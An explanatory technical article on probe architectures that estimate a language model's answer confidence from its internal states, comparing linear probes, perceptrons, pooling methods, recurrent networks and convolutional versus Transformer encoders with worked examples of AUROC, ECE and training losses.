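# Neural network architectures for estimating confidence from a language model's internal states

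## What does it mean to estimate confidence from a model's internal states?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. It answers questions fluently whether or not the answers are true, and a false answer is often worded just like a true one. Confidence estimation attaches a number to each answer so that a user or another program can decide whether to rely on it. *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definition of confidence as the probability that the model's prediction is correct.

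One can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words, by asking it how sure it is, or by sampling many answers and measuring how often they agree. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared these kinds of methods with trained probes on eight openly available models and found the probes most reliable. A probe is a small second network trained on the numbers that the language model, called the base model, computes internally. This approach requires access to the base model's weights and a set of labelled examples.

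*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two probabilities, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is right, which is what confidence in a given answer means. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get the question right, judged before anyone has seen an answer. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is right six times. Its P(IK) for that question is about 0.6, while a good estimate of P(True) would be high for the six right answers and low for the other four.

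### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that turns up often in this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers. Writing h(l) for a token's vector after layer l, each layer performs the update

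h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

The term a(l) is the attention output. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens: in "The capital of Connecticut is", it is the only route by which the vector at "is" can take up anything about Connecticut. The term m(l) is the feed-forward output, which a small network computes from each token's vector separately, after the attention output has gone in. Beigi and colleagues cite evidence that these feed-forward parts work somewhat like a store of facts, in which a pattern in the vector serves as the key. (Real models also rescale the vectors inside each layer, which the equation leaves out.)

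The vector h(l) is the token's hidden state at layer l. Each layer adds to the previous vector rather than replacing it, so coordinate 1,700 at layer 12 and at layer 13 belongs to the same running sum. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it and repeats. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so only the states of the answer's last token can reflect the whole answer.

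### The activation tensor

Collect every hidden state of one answer and the result is a three-way array, which Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, call the activation tensor. Its axes are layers, tokens and hidden coordinates. Answers differ in length, so the token axis does too, and a common remedy is to fix one length for all. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, cut longer answers at 96 tokens and filled up shorter ones with zeros. For LLaMA-2-7B that gives

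32 layers × 96 tokens × 4,096 coordinates = 12,582,912 numbers,

which at two bytes each is about 25 MB for a single answer. Their 10,500 answers for training and development come to roughly 264 GB. Longer answers from deeper models are worse: Bar-Shalom and colleagues put a case with 50 layers and 512 tokens at 0.2 GB per answer. Most methods therefore shrink the tensor before any learning starts. The version that Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own probe reads, with the layers reduced to eight groups and the answer held to 100 tokens, takes 6.25 MiB by the count in *ActMap* (2026), whose own method compresses an answer to 96 KiB.

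It is not obvious that these numbers should hold anything about correctness that the text lacks. Beigi and colleagues offer a formal argument. Let X be the question, Y the answer, C its correctness and Θ the internal states. Then

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε,

where the left side measures how much the states reveal about correctness to someone who already has the question and the answer. Δ is how much more the states reveal about the true answer than the written answer does, and ε is the doubt about the true answer that remains once one has the question, the written answer and a verdict on it. The argument assumes that Δ is large and ε small. Taken literally, though, it has a problem. With the base model's weights fixed, the text determines every hidden state exactly, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power could recreate the states from the text. In the strict sense of information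 theory the states then add nothing. What they do offer is work already done. The base model has spent billions of operations turning the text into a form from which a small network may be able to pick out correctness, and how easily it can do so depends on how that small network is built.

### Making a training set

A probe needs right and wrong answers written by the base model itself, because a question that one model gets right another may get wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They ask the base model questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" (Hartford), and let it answer freely. They then compare each answer with the reference, label it 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and store this correctness label with the hidden states. They leave out refusals, which are easy to recognise without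 a probe.

The comparison step can mislabel answers. A program that searches for "Hartford" in the answer would accept "It is New Haven, not Hartford". Salehmohamed and colleagues began with a search of that sort, fell back on a similarity score with a cut-off of 0.72, and separately had a second language model judge every answer; they trained mainly on those judgments. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) accepted an answer if its word overlap with the references reached 0.7 on average, or if a learned similarity score passed 0.5 for any one reference. A probe therefore estimates the chance that a particular marking rule accepts the answer, which is probably close to the chance of being right for short factual answers but may not be for longer ones.

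Training works by cross-entropy, a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the probe outputs probability p for an answer with label z, the penalty is

−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)].

A confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. A confidence of 0.999 in a wrong answer receives a penalty of 6.9. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average penalty and leaves the base model's weights frozen. Because the base model does not change, researchers can reuse its stored states to train any number of probes, and the labels stay valid.

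### Ranking and calibration

A probe's output can be good in two separate ways. It can rank well, giving right answers higher numbers than wrong ones. It can also be well calibrated, meaning the numbers match how often the answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

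The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the n answers into bins by confidence, and for each bin B compare the average confidence, conf(B), with the share of right answers, acc(B). Then

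ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|,

where |B| is the number of answers in the bin and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose a probe scores ten answers, of which four are right. It gives the right ones 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. The six wrong ones get 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.72. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and in all 24 the right answer has the higher score, so AUROC is 1.0. The bins look like this:

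| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.51, which is very poor. A user who trusted every answer scored above 0.5 would accept all ten and be wrong about six, while a cut-off of 0.9 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Conversely, a probe that outputs 0.4 for every one of these answers has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

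*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports something like the first case. Azaria and Mitchell tested a probe on 245 sentences that the base model, OPT-6.7b, had written, about half of them true. The probe, which read layer 28, reached an AUROC of 0.76, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it classified only 64% of the sentences correctly because it labelled too many as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

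Calibration is often easy to repair. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw output s, before its conversion into a probability, and replaces the confidence with σ(us + v), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and u and v are two numbers fitted on held-out answers. As long as u is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC. Temperature scaling, a simpler version that Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective, fits only u. It would not fix the ten-answer example, because without v a confidence above 0.5 cannot fall below 0.5. This matters when comparing architectures, because rescaling may remove a difference in ECE but cannot remove one in AUROC.

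ECE values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers group predictions differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Calibration also depends on how often the base model is right. When Mahaut and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the models got between about 11% and 27% of the answers right. A probe trained on half right and half wrong answers would tend to be overconfident there, even if it ranked the answers perfectly. Larger networks may also be harder to keep calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider image classifiers made fewer errors but had higher ECE. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the cross-entropy by pushing its confidences towards 0 and 1, and a large probe could do the same.

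Sharma and colleagues point out that when a test pools answers to many questions, a probe can get a high AUROC by detecting which questions are hard, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They therefore also compute AUROC within each question, over several sampled answers. A probe that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however high its pooled AUROC.

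### How a probe is put together

Almost every probe uses some or all of the same four steps: select some of the internal states, encode them, pool the result into one short vector, and use that vector to classify the answer as right or wrong. The simplest probes skip encoding and pooling. A linear probe selects one hidden state h and computes σ(w·h + b), which for LLaMA-2-7B means 4,096 weights in w and a bias b. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses all four steps. It selects the last token's hidden state at every layer, runs these vectors through a small Transformer to produce one summary vector, and passes that to a linear classifier. Bar-Shalom and colleagues pool before encoding, to reduce the tensor of internal states to a manageable size.

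A linear classifier fitted to the whole flattened tensor would have 12.6 million weights, and Salehmohamed and colleagues had only 10,500 labelled answers to train on. With so many more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the training answers perfectly, but most of them would be useless on new answers. The network needs an inductive bias that favours the settings that also work on new answers. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions in a network's design that make some patterns easier to learn than others. Frasca argues in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* that learning from these arrays works well only when the bias matches their structure. Convolution and self-attention are the two main ways to build in such a bias.

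A convolution computes each output from a small window of neighbouring entries and uses the same weights at every position. On a row of numbers x, a window of width three gives

y(i) = w₁x(i−1) + w₂x(i) + w₃x(i+1),

and the three weights are all there is to learn, however long the row. On a two-dimensional array the window is a small rectangle. Stacking convolutions widens the view, so that two of width three cover five entries and three cover seven. A convolutional network applies many such windows in parallel, layer upon layer. The design assumes locality, meaning that entries next to each other belong together, and it assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Photographs satisfy both assumptions well: an edge consists of adjacent pixels, and an edge in one corner is much like an edge in another. If someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, no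 information would be lost, but a convolutional network would lose most of its advantage.

Self-attention, the mechanism behind the base model's own attention outputs, uses learned linear maps to compute three new vectors from each input vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of vector i's query with vector j's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores for i into positive weights that add up to one. The output for i is the weighted average of all the values. The operation ignores order, so a distant vector can count for as much as a neighbour. Designers who want order to matter add a code for each position. Self-attention does assume that the numbers are already grouped into meaningful vectors, and that the contents of those vectors show which ones are relevant to each other. Because it assumes less about position, it generally needs more data to learn a local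 pattern that is built into a convolution. It also compares every vector with every other, so treating each of the 32 × 96 hidden states as one vector gives 3,072 vectors and about 9.4 million pairs.

Both designs leave open which activations to treat as neighbours and which to group into a vector. Bar-Shalom and colleagues liken the activation tensor to an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and hidden coordinates as colour channels. Beigi and colleagues form an image from a single token, with layers as rows, hidden coordinates as columns, and hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs as the three channels. Only a convolution over the second image assumes that adjacent hidden coordinates are related.

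### Early history

Researchers were training models to judge other models' output before large language models existed, as Blatz and colleagues did for machine translation in 2004. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues attached ConfidNet, a close forerunner of today's probes, to image classifiers. They froze a trained classifier and passed the features from its next-to-last layer through five further layers to produce a single confidence score. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the feature extractor, which improved the results a little further.

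Their main idea was to train ConfidNet to predict the probability that the classifier had given to the true class, rather than whether the classifier was right. If that probability is above one half, the classifier must have been right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier must have been wrong. Unlike a right-or-wrong label, this target also separates near misses from gross errors, which helps when errors are scarce. On the image set CIFAR-10, a measure of how well the scores pick out errors rose from 45.4% for the classifier's own top probability to 48.0% with right-or-wrong labels and 49.9% with the new target. The gain in AUROC over the classifier's own probability was much smaller, from 91.5% to 92.1%. Making the confidence network deeper did not help, according to the follow-up paper *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020).

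Free-text answers have no fixed list of classes, so ConfidNet's target does not carry over directly. Kadavath and colleagues made a rough counterpart by sampling 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output unit to the language model to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know". With their largest model, which had 52 billion weights, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They fine-tuned the whole language model along with the new unit, so this was not yet a probe on a frozen model.

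They also worried that the unit might be measuring how hard a question was for any model. To check, they trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other got right (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but a good part of it may well have reflected how hard the question was.

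Azaria and Mitchell kept the language model frozen. Their method, SAPLMA, takes the hidden state of a statement's last token from one layer and feeds it into a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained this network on true and false statements about five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the statements were given to the language model rather than written by it. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. SAPLMA is still used, for example in *LUMOS* (2026).

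SAPLMA takes 4,096 numbers per statement as input, a tiny part of what the base model computes. Azaria and Mitchell mention two possible extensions, which are to combine several layers and to use the states of all the words in a statement instead of only the last word.

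## How well do simple probes on a single layer work?

A probe on a single layer uses only a small part of the activation tensor. For LLaMA-2-7B, that is one layer of 32, and often only one token's activations from that layer. Such probes are still fairly hard to beat. Several groups have tried more elaborate designs and then gone back to a linear probe. The more elaborate designs that did outperform simple probes did not always do so on both ranking and calibration.

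### Linear probes and perceptrons

The confidence from a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), rises as the hidden state h moves in the direction of w and doesn't change when h moves at right angles to w. Each coordinate of h adds to w·h regardless of the others' values, so the probe cannot learn that a high value in coordinate 12 should lower the confidence only when coordinate 900 is also high.

A multilayer perceptron can learn such a rule. With one hidden layer it computes

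p = σ(w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ picks out its own direction, and ReLU makes that direction count only beyond a threshold. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA is a perceptron with three hidden layers. The price is size. On a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 weights and a perceptron with 512 hidden units has about 2.1 million. Neither design assumes locality: if someone shuffled the hidden coordinates in the same way for every answer, both would train just as well as before.

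Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared linear probes with perceptrons on five openly available models. Kale asked each model how confident it was, either before or after it answered, and took the hidden state at the end of that request. Each probe trained on 600 examples from one domain and faced 400 new ones. For the states after answering, the average ECE was:

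| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Linear (ridge regression) | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Perceptron, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Perceptron, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Logistic regression is the linear probe above, trained with cross-entropy. Ridge regression fits a linear formula by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

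The perceptrons are very poorly calibrated. A probe that is always certain, one way or the other, has an ECE equal to its error rate, so near-random guesses made with full certainty would give an ECE of about 0.48. Kale attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible with 600 examples. But Kale compares the architectures only on ECE, which rescaling can often repair, and did not tune the settings of each one. The comparison is good evidence that an untuned perceptron is a poor choice with a few hundred examples, though it doesn't show that the perceptrons ranked answers worse.

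Kale uses distillation to improve confidence estimates made before the model answers. A linear probe first assigns each training example a confidence based on the states after the answer. A second linear probe then learns to predict that confidence, a graded target like ConfidNet's, from the states before the answer. On factual questions, distillation raised the early probe's average AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the probe that reads the states after the answer. Kale also tried perceptrons for the second step, and their ECE was again far higher (0.337 for one layer, compared with 0.121 for ridge regression).

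Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, gave perceptrons a better chance by training them with dropout and early stopping, two standard guards against overfitting. They wanted to predict the average reward that Qwen3-4B would earn on a mathematics problem, to make its reinforcement learning more stable. This average reward is the share of attempts that succeed, so it corresponds to P(IK) and not to confidence in one answer. The probe's inputs were two average hidden states from layer 19, one over the last ten prompt tokens and one over the last ten reasoning tokens, and three averages of the model's uncertainty about its next token.

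Linear ridge regression reached a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the measured success rates (1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship). Seven perceptrons of various sizes reached between 0.754 and 0.814, though one with three layers of 1,024 units had a lower mean absolute error than the linear probe (0.117 versus 0.124). The perceptrons' correlations showed no clear trend with depth (seven layers gave 0.763 and nine gave 0.814), so some of the spread is probably noise from training. Choi and colleagues kept the linear probe, partly because they have to refit it at every training step.

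Their test did little to distinguish between architectures, though, because much of the signal was available to any design. The uncertainty numbers alone gave a correlation of 0.780, and a linear probe on layer 1 that also used those numbers reached 0.807. Separately, Choi and colleagues compared their probe with a second full-size language model that they had trained for the same task. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, but it also had access to the original model's reasoning, while the second model was given only the problem.

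### Pooling over tokens

The states of an answer at one layer form a matrix A, with one row per token. A pooled probe reduces A to a fixed size, regardless of the answer's length. Mean pooling averages the rows and applies a linear probe to the average. This is equivalent to scoring each token with the linear probe and averaging the scores, so in a 100-token answer, a sign of error at one token gets only a hundredth of the weight.

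Attention pooling learns how much each token should count. Tyagi and Heimersheim write the score compactly in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025):

s = softmax(Aq)ᵀ Av.

q and v are learned vectors with one entry per hidden coordinate. The product Aq gives each token a relevance score, which softmax turns into a weight. Av gives each token a correctness score, and s is the weighted average of those scores. The confidence is σ(s), usually with a bias added. The probe uses the same query for all answers, so each token gets a single weight, unlike in full self-attention.

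Suppose an answer has three tokens, "It's", "Hartford" and a full stop, and each hidden state has two coordinates. Let q = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), with no bias.

| Token | Hidden state | Relevance r | exp(r) | Weight | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | (0, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.107 | −1 |
| Hartford | (2, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.787 | 3 |
| full stop | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 9.39, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The score is

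0.107 × (−1) + 0.787 × 3 + 0.107 × 0 = 2.25,

for a confidence of 0.90. Mean pooling with the same v would give a score of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.66, and a probe on the last token alone would give 0.5. (A real full stop's hidden state would also reflect "Hartford", and each probe would learn its own v.) If q were zero, every token would get a weight of one third, which is mean pooling. Designers often start training at or near that point, so the probe begins as an average and departs from it only if the labels reward doing so.

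Covariance pooling keeps track of which features occur together. It comes from Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, a 2026 research note from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. For an answer of N tokens it computes

M = (1/N) (AL)ᵀ(AR),

where L and R are learned matrices that each reduce a hidden state to k numbers. The entry of M in row i and column j is the product of the i-th number from L and the j-th from R, averaged over tokens. A linear classifier then reads all k² entries.

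Suppose one coordinate is 1 at tokens that state a date, and another is 1 where the base model spread its next-token probabilities widely. In a two-token answer, the states are (1, 1) and (0, 0) if both coordinates are 1 at the same token, or (1, 0) and (0, 1) if they are 1 at different tokens. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) either way. The average product of the two coordinates is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so covariance pooling can distinguish an uncertain date from a date beside an uncertain filler word. Attention pooling could too, if q learned to favour dates. Goodfire tested covariance pooling only on models of DNA, where it predicted measured gene activity much better than mean pooling did.

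For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, mean pooling needs 4,097 weights, attention pooling 8,193 and covariance pooling with k = 64 about 528,000. In these basic forms, all three produce the same output when the tokens' hidden states are rearranged, so their performance doesn't depend on processing neighboring tokens together.

Learned weights help on some tasks but not others. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes on a wide range of text-classification tasks, none of them about confidence. Mean pooling did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean pooling on the first collection but were not clearly better than the last token on the second. That is a little surprising, because EleutherAI's version includes a term for position and so could have represented the last-token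 probe as a special case, but training did not reliably find that solution.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows the clearest advantage for attention probes over linear ones. It used both to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%, which is little better than chance. An attention probe trained on random labels also stayed near chance, so the successful probe was not simply computing the answers itself. But the probes predicted which option the model would choose, not whether that option was correct, and a model can be as confident in a wrong option as in a right one.

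The gains look smaller for predicting correctness. In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model that takes images and text would answer correctly. A last-token probe did worse when the model was given an image (AUROC 0.819) than when it was given a caption of that image (0.853). Attention pooling cut this gap from 3.3 points to 1.3, so some of the information that had seemed missing was present at other tokens.

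Attention pooling can also fail when there are too few examples to learn from. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, it did consistently worse than a mean-pooled linear probe when one class was rare and hidden states were re-expressed as distances to reference examples. Balancing the classes helped substantially. The paper's explanation is that the probe must learn which tokens to weight as well as which features to detect, and a rare class gives it few examples to learn from. The two designs performed similarly on ordinary hidden states. Still, a confidence probe could run short of examples in the same way if the base model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

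### A forecasting study with 756 probes

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the three pooling designs predict whether an answer is correct. Its main base model, EF-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast events. The model receives a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with some news articles. It reasons at length, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Another language model grades the answers. About 37% are correct, while the stated probabilities average around 50%.

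The study trained 756 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers, three pooling designs and seven reading points. The first reading point is just before the reasoning and the last is just after it. Each probe pools over everything up to its reading point. The test set had 302 questions with ten answers each.

Probes on layers 19 to 24 ranked answers best, reaching an AUROC of about 0.76 before the reasoning began. All ten answers to a question share the same hidden states at that point, so they get the same score. The 0.76 therefore comes entirely from telling questions apart, which is the weakness of pooled AUROC that Sharma and colleagues point out. Part of it may come from detecting whether the articles contained the answer, since EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not.

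Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe that reads layer 21 late in the reasoning, and its AUROC was also about 0.76. They report that ranking improves when the probe reads later, but the improvement must be small at the best layers. One reason may be that the model settles much of its forecast early. When they made a larger model of the same family answer without reasoning, it gave its own most common answer on 67% of the test questions.

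The stated probabilities ranked answers just as well as the chosen probe, again with an AUROC of about 0.76, but they were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 against the probe's 0.044. When EF-8B stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The probe seems to respond to much the same things as the stated probability. In 1,792 trials, Sarfati and colleagues removed a real article or inserted a false one, and in 84% of them an attention probe's confidence moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

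Among the pooling designs, attention ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident. Covariance pooling ranked them just as well and was much better calibrated. Size alone can't explain the attention probe's overconfidence, because the covariance probe has more than sixty times as many weights. The difference in calibration may matter less than it seems, because the researchers used every probe's raw output, and Platt scaling might have removed most of the overconfidence. They also appear to have picked the winning layer and pooling design from scores on the same 3,020 test answers, which would slightly inflate the winner's scores.

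Sarfati and colleagues repeated the exercise on two other base models, choosing layers and designs on separate validation data. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the best AUROC, at 0.790, but they recommend a mean-pooled probe for practical use, with an AUROC of 0.768 and an ECE of 0.054. On GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had the best AUROC, at 0.783, but a linear probe had a slightly lower ECE (0.097 against 0.102). The best design thus depended on the base model and on whether the goal was ranking or calibration. However, these gaps are small, and the uncertainty they report for other AUROC differences on these models is at least ±0.04, so the results don't support a firm ranking of the designs.

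The study's most impressive result came from its simplest kind of probe, a linear one trained on a single hidden state of the ordinary Qwen3-8B, just before the final answer to a math problem. On 580 answers to competition problems harder than most of the training questions, the probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a score based on the model's own token probabilities. The probe also had a lower ECE, 0.083 compared with 0.270. A larger architecture is worth its extra weights only if it beats figures like these on the same data.

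### Reading the answer in order

Unlike pooling, a recurrent network takes word order into account. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent probe for the bank Capital One. Llama 3.1 8B answers questions from the bank's customer-support staff using internal documents, and the bank would rather show no answer than a wrong one.

Their probe feeds the hidden states of the answer's tokens from one layer, either 16 or 32, in order into a long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each token, the LSTM updates a memory vector by combining it with the incoming hidden state, using learned gates to set how much of each to keep. After the last token, a linear classifier converts the memory into a confidence. Because information from early tokens must pass through many updates, the design mildly favours patterns among nearby tokens, a form of locality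 that applies only along the token axis.

The LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.634 for a fine-tuned commercial model that checks answers against their source documents. Huang and colleagues then raised the LSTM's AUROC to 0.772 by adding a second training penalty, on the gap between the average confidence in a batch of examples and the share that the probe classified correctly. In use, about 90% of the system's answers were right, and withholding the 30% of answers with a confidence below 0.5 raised that to 95%. Using layer 16 instead of layer 32 worked as well and cut the average time per answer from 221 to 139 milliseconds.

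It is unknown how much reading the tokens in order helped. Huang and colleagues write that a simple perceptron is inadequate because it misses the order of the tokens, but they report no results for one. None of their baselines is a probe on hidden states, so the gain over those baselines may come entirely from using the hidden states. The obvious comparison would have been a mean-pooled linear probe on the same tokens, or the same LSTM trained on shuffled tokens. The difference may be modest, since the base model's attention has already carried information from earlier tokens to later ones. Outsiders can't check because the data are confidential.

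### The cost of choosing one layer and one token

Every probe in this section reads a layer chosen in advance, and how much that choice matters varies widely between studies. Choi and colleagues found that it made little difference in Qwen3-4B, where the correlation stayed between 0.807 and 0.834 across 18 layers. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect in LLaVA-1.5. On questions about whether an object appears in a picture, a linear probe on the final layer had an AUROC of 0.620, while a probe on the best layer had 0.956. The two probes may have differed in more than their layer, but other differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

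Kale's results by layer fall in between. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, the probe on the states after answering had an AUROC of 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.66 at layer 32. The best layer also depends on the metric. For Qwen3-14B on logic questions, layer 32 had the highest AUROC of the four layers tested, 0.80, but also the worst ECE, 0.24. Kale chose layers by ECE, so would have rejected layer 32 even though it ranked answers best.

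Choosing which token to probe raises a similar problem. The last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer, but the base model computes it to predict what comes next, and a sign of error from twenty tokens earlier may have faded by then. Zeng and colleagues searched over positions and layers and found that the last token was the best fixed position, but attention pooling still improved on it.

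A search over layers and tokens, often displayed as a heatmap, finds the position where a probe works best on average. The search requires labelled answers, and the best position may differ for other kinds of questions. Even on questions like those used in the search, the position that works best on average may not be the best one for each answer. For example, one error might show most clearly at layer 14 on a person's name, and another at layer 22 on a date. Attention pooling can pick up the signal at different tokens, but only within one layer.

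## Does a convolutional network read internal states better than a Transformer?

Unlike attention pooling on a single layer, InternalInspector (Beigi et al., 2024) reads every layer but only one token. Beigi and colleagues compared two encoders for it, a convolutional network (CNN) and a Transformer, on the internal states of LLaMA-2-7B. They concluded that the CNN was generally better, probably because it was good at "capturing the local structure of internal states".

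Although this result is for a base model from 2023, it still matters because the explanation is a claim about internal states in general, and researchers still use InternalInspector as a baseline. The published numbers give the explanation little support.

### One token as a three-channel image

InternalInspector reads one token's hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs as the three colour channels of an image, with layers as rows and hidden coordinates as columns. For LLaMA-2-7B the image has

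32 × 4,096 × 3 = 393,216 numbers.

The token is the last one in the input, so the base model starts its answer from these states. For a multiple-choice question, they determine which letter the model outputs. For a longer answer, the model hasn't generated most of the words yet, so the probe's output is closer to P(IK) than to confidence in a finished answer.

The CNN is ResNet-18, an image-recognition network from 2016. In its standard form, the first convolution applies 64 sets of weights to windows of 7 by 7 entries across all three channels. The window moves two entries at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. Later stages halve them four more times, so the 32-by-4,096 grid shrinks to 1 by 128 while the number of channels grows from 3 to 512. Each of the 128 cells can depend on all 32 layers and up to 435 adjacent hidden coordinates. The network averages these cells into one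 vector of 512 numbers, and a three-layer perceptron turns that vector into a confidence.

The averaging step assumes that a pattern's position along the 4,096 hidden coordinates does not matter. Apart from small effects at the edges, a pattern near coordinate 300 counts the same as one near coordinate 3,000. This assumption is doubtful because adjacent coordinates have no obvious relation to each other, unlike neighbouring layers, which belong to the same running sum.

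The Transformer has eight layers of self-attention and works on vectors of 768 numbers. It has no input embedding, the learned map that usually converts raw inputs into vectors of the right size, and Beigi and colleagues don't explain how they turned states of 4,096 numbers into vectors of 768. They may have cut up the array, since its 393,216 numbers divide exactly into 512 such vectors. Each vector would then be an arbitrary slice of one or two states, which would handicap the Transformer because self-attention relies on each vector being a meaningful unit.

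Such a Transformer, with the usual proportions, has about 57 million weights, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The two encoders therefore differ in size as well as locality, and perhaps also in how sensibly they group the numbers.

### Training on pairs of answers

Beigi and colleagues train both encoders with two penalties at once. One is the usual cross-entropy on the final confidence. The other is a contrastive loss, which acts on the short vector z that the encoder produces for each answer. For every answer j in a training batch, they draw one other answer with the same label, whose vector is z⁺, and several answers with the opposite label, whose vectors are z⁻. The penalty is

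−Σⱼ log [ exp(zⱼ·zⱼ⁺/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ·zⱼ⁻/τ) ],

where the inner sum runs over the opposite-label answers and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. A small τ exaggerates differences between the dot products.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a right answer has dot products of 0.6 with another right answer and 0.4 and 0.2 with two wrong answers. The penalty for that answer is −1.2 + log(e^0.8 + e^0.4) = 0.11. If training moves the right answers closer together, to a dot product of 0.9, and pushes the wrong ones away, to −0.4 and −0.6, the penalty falls to −2.09.

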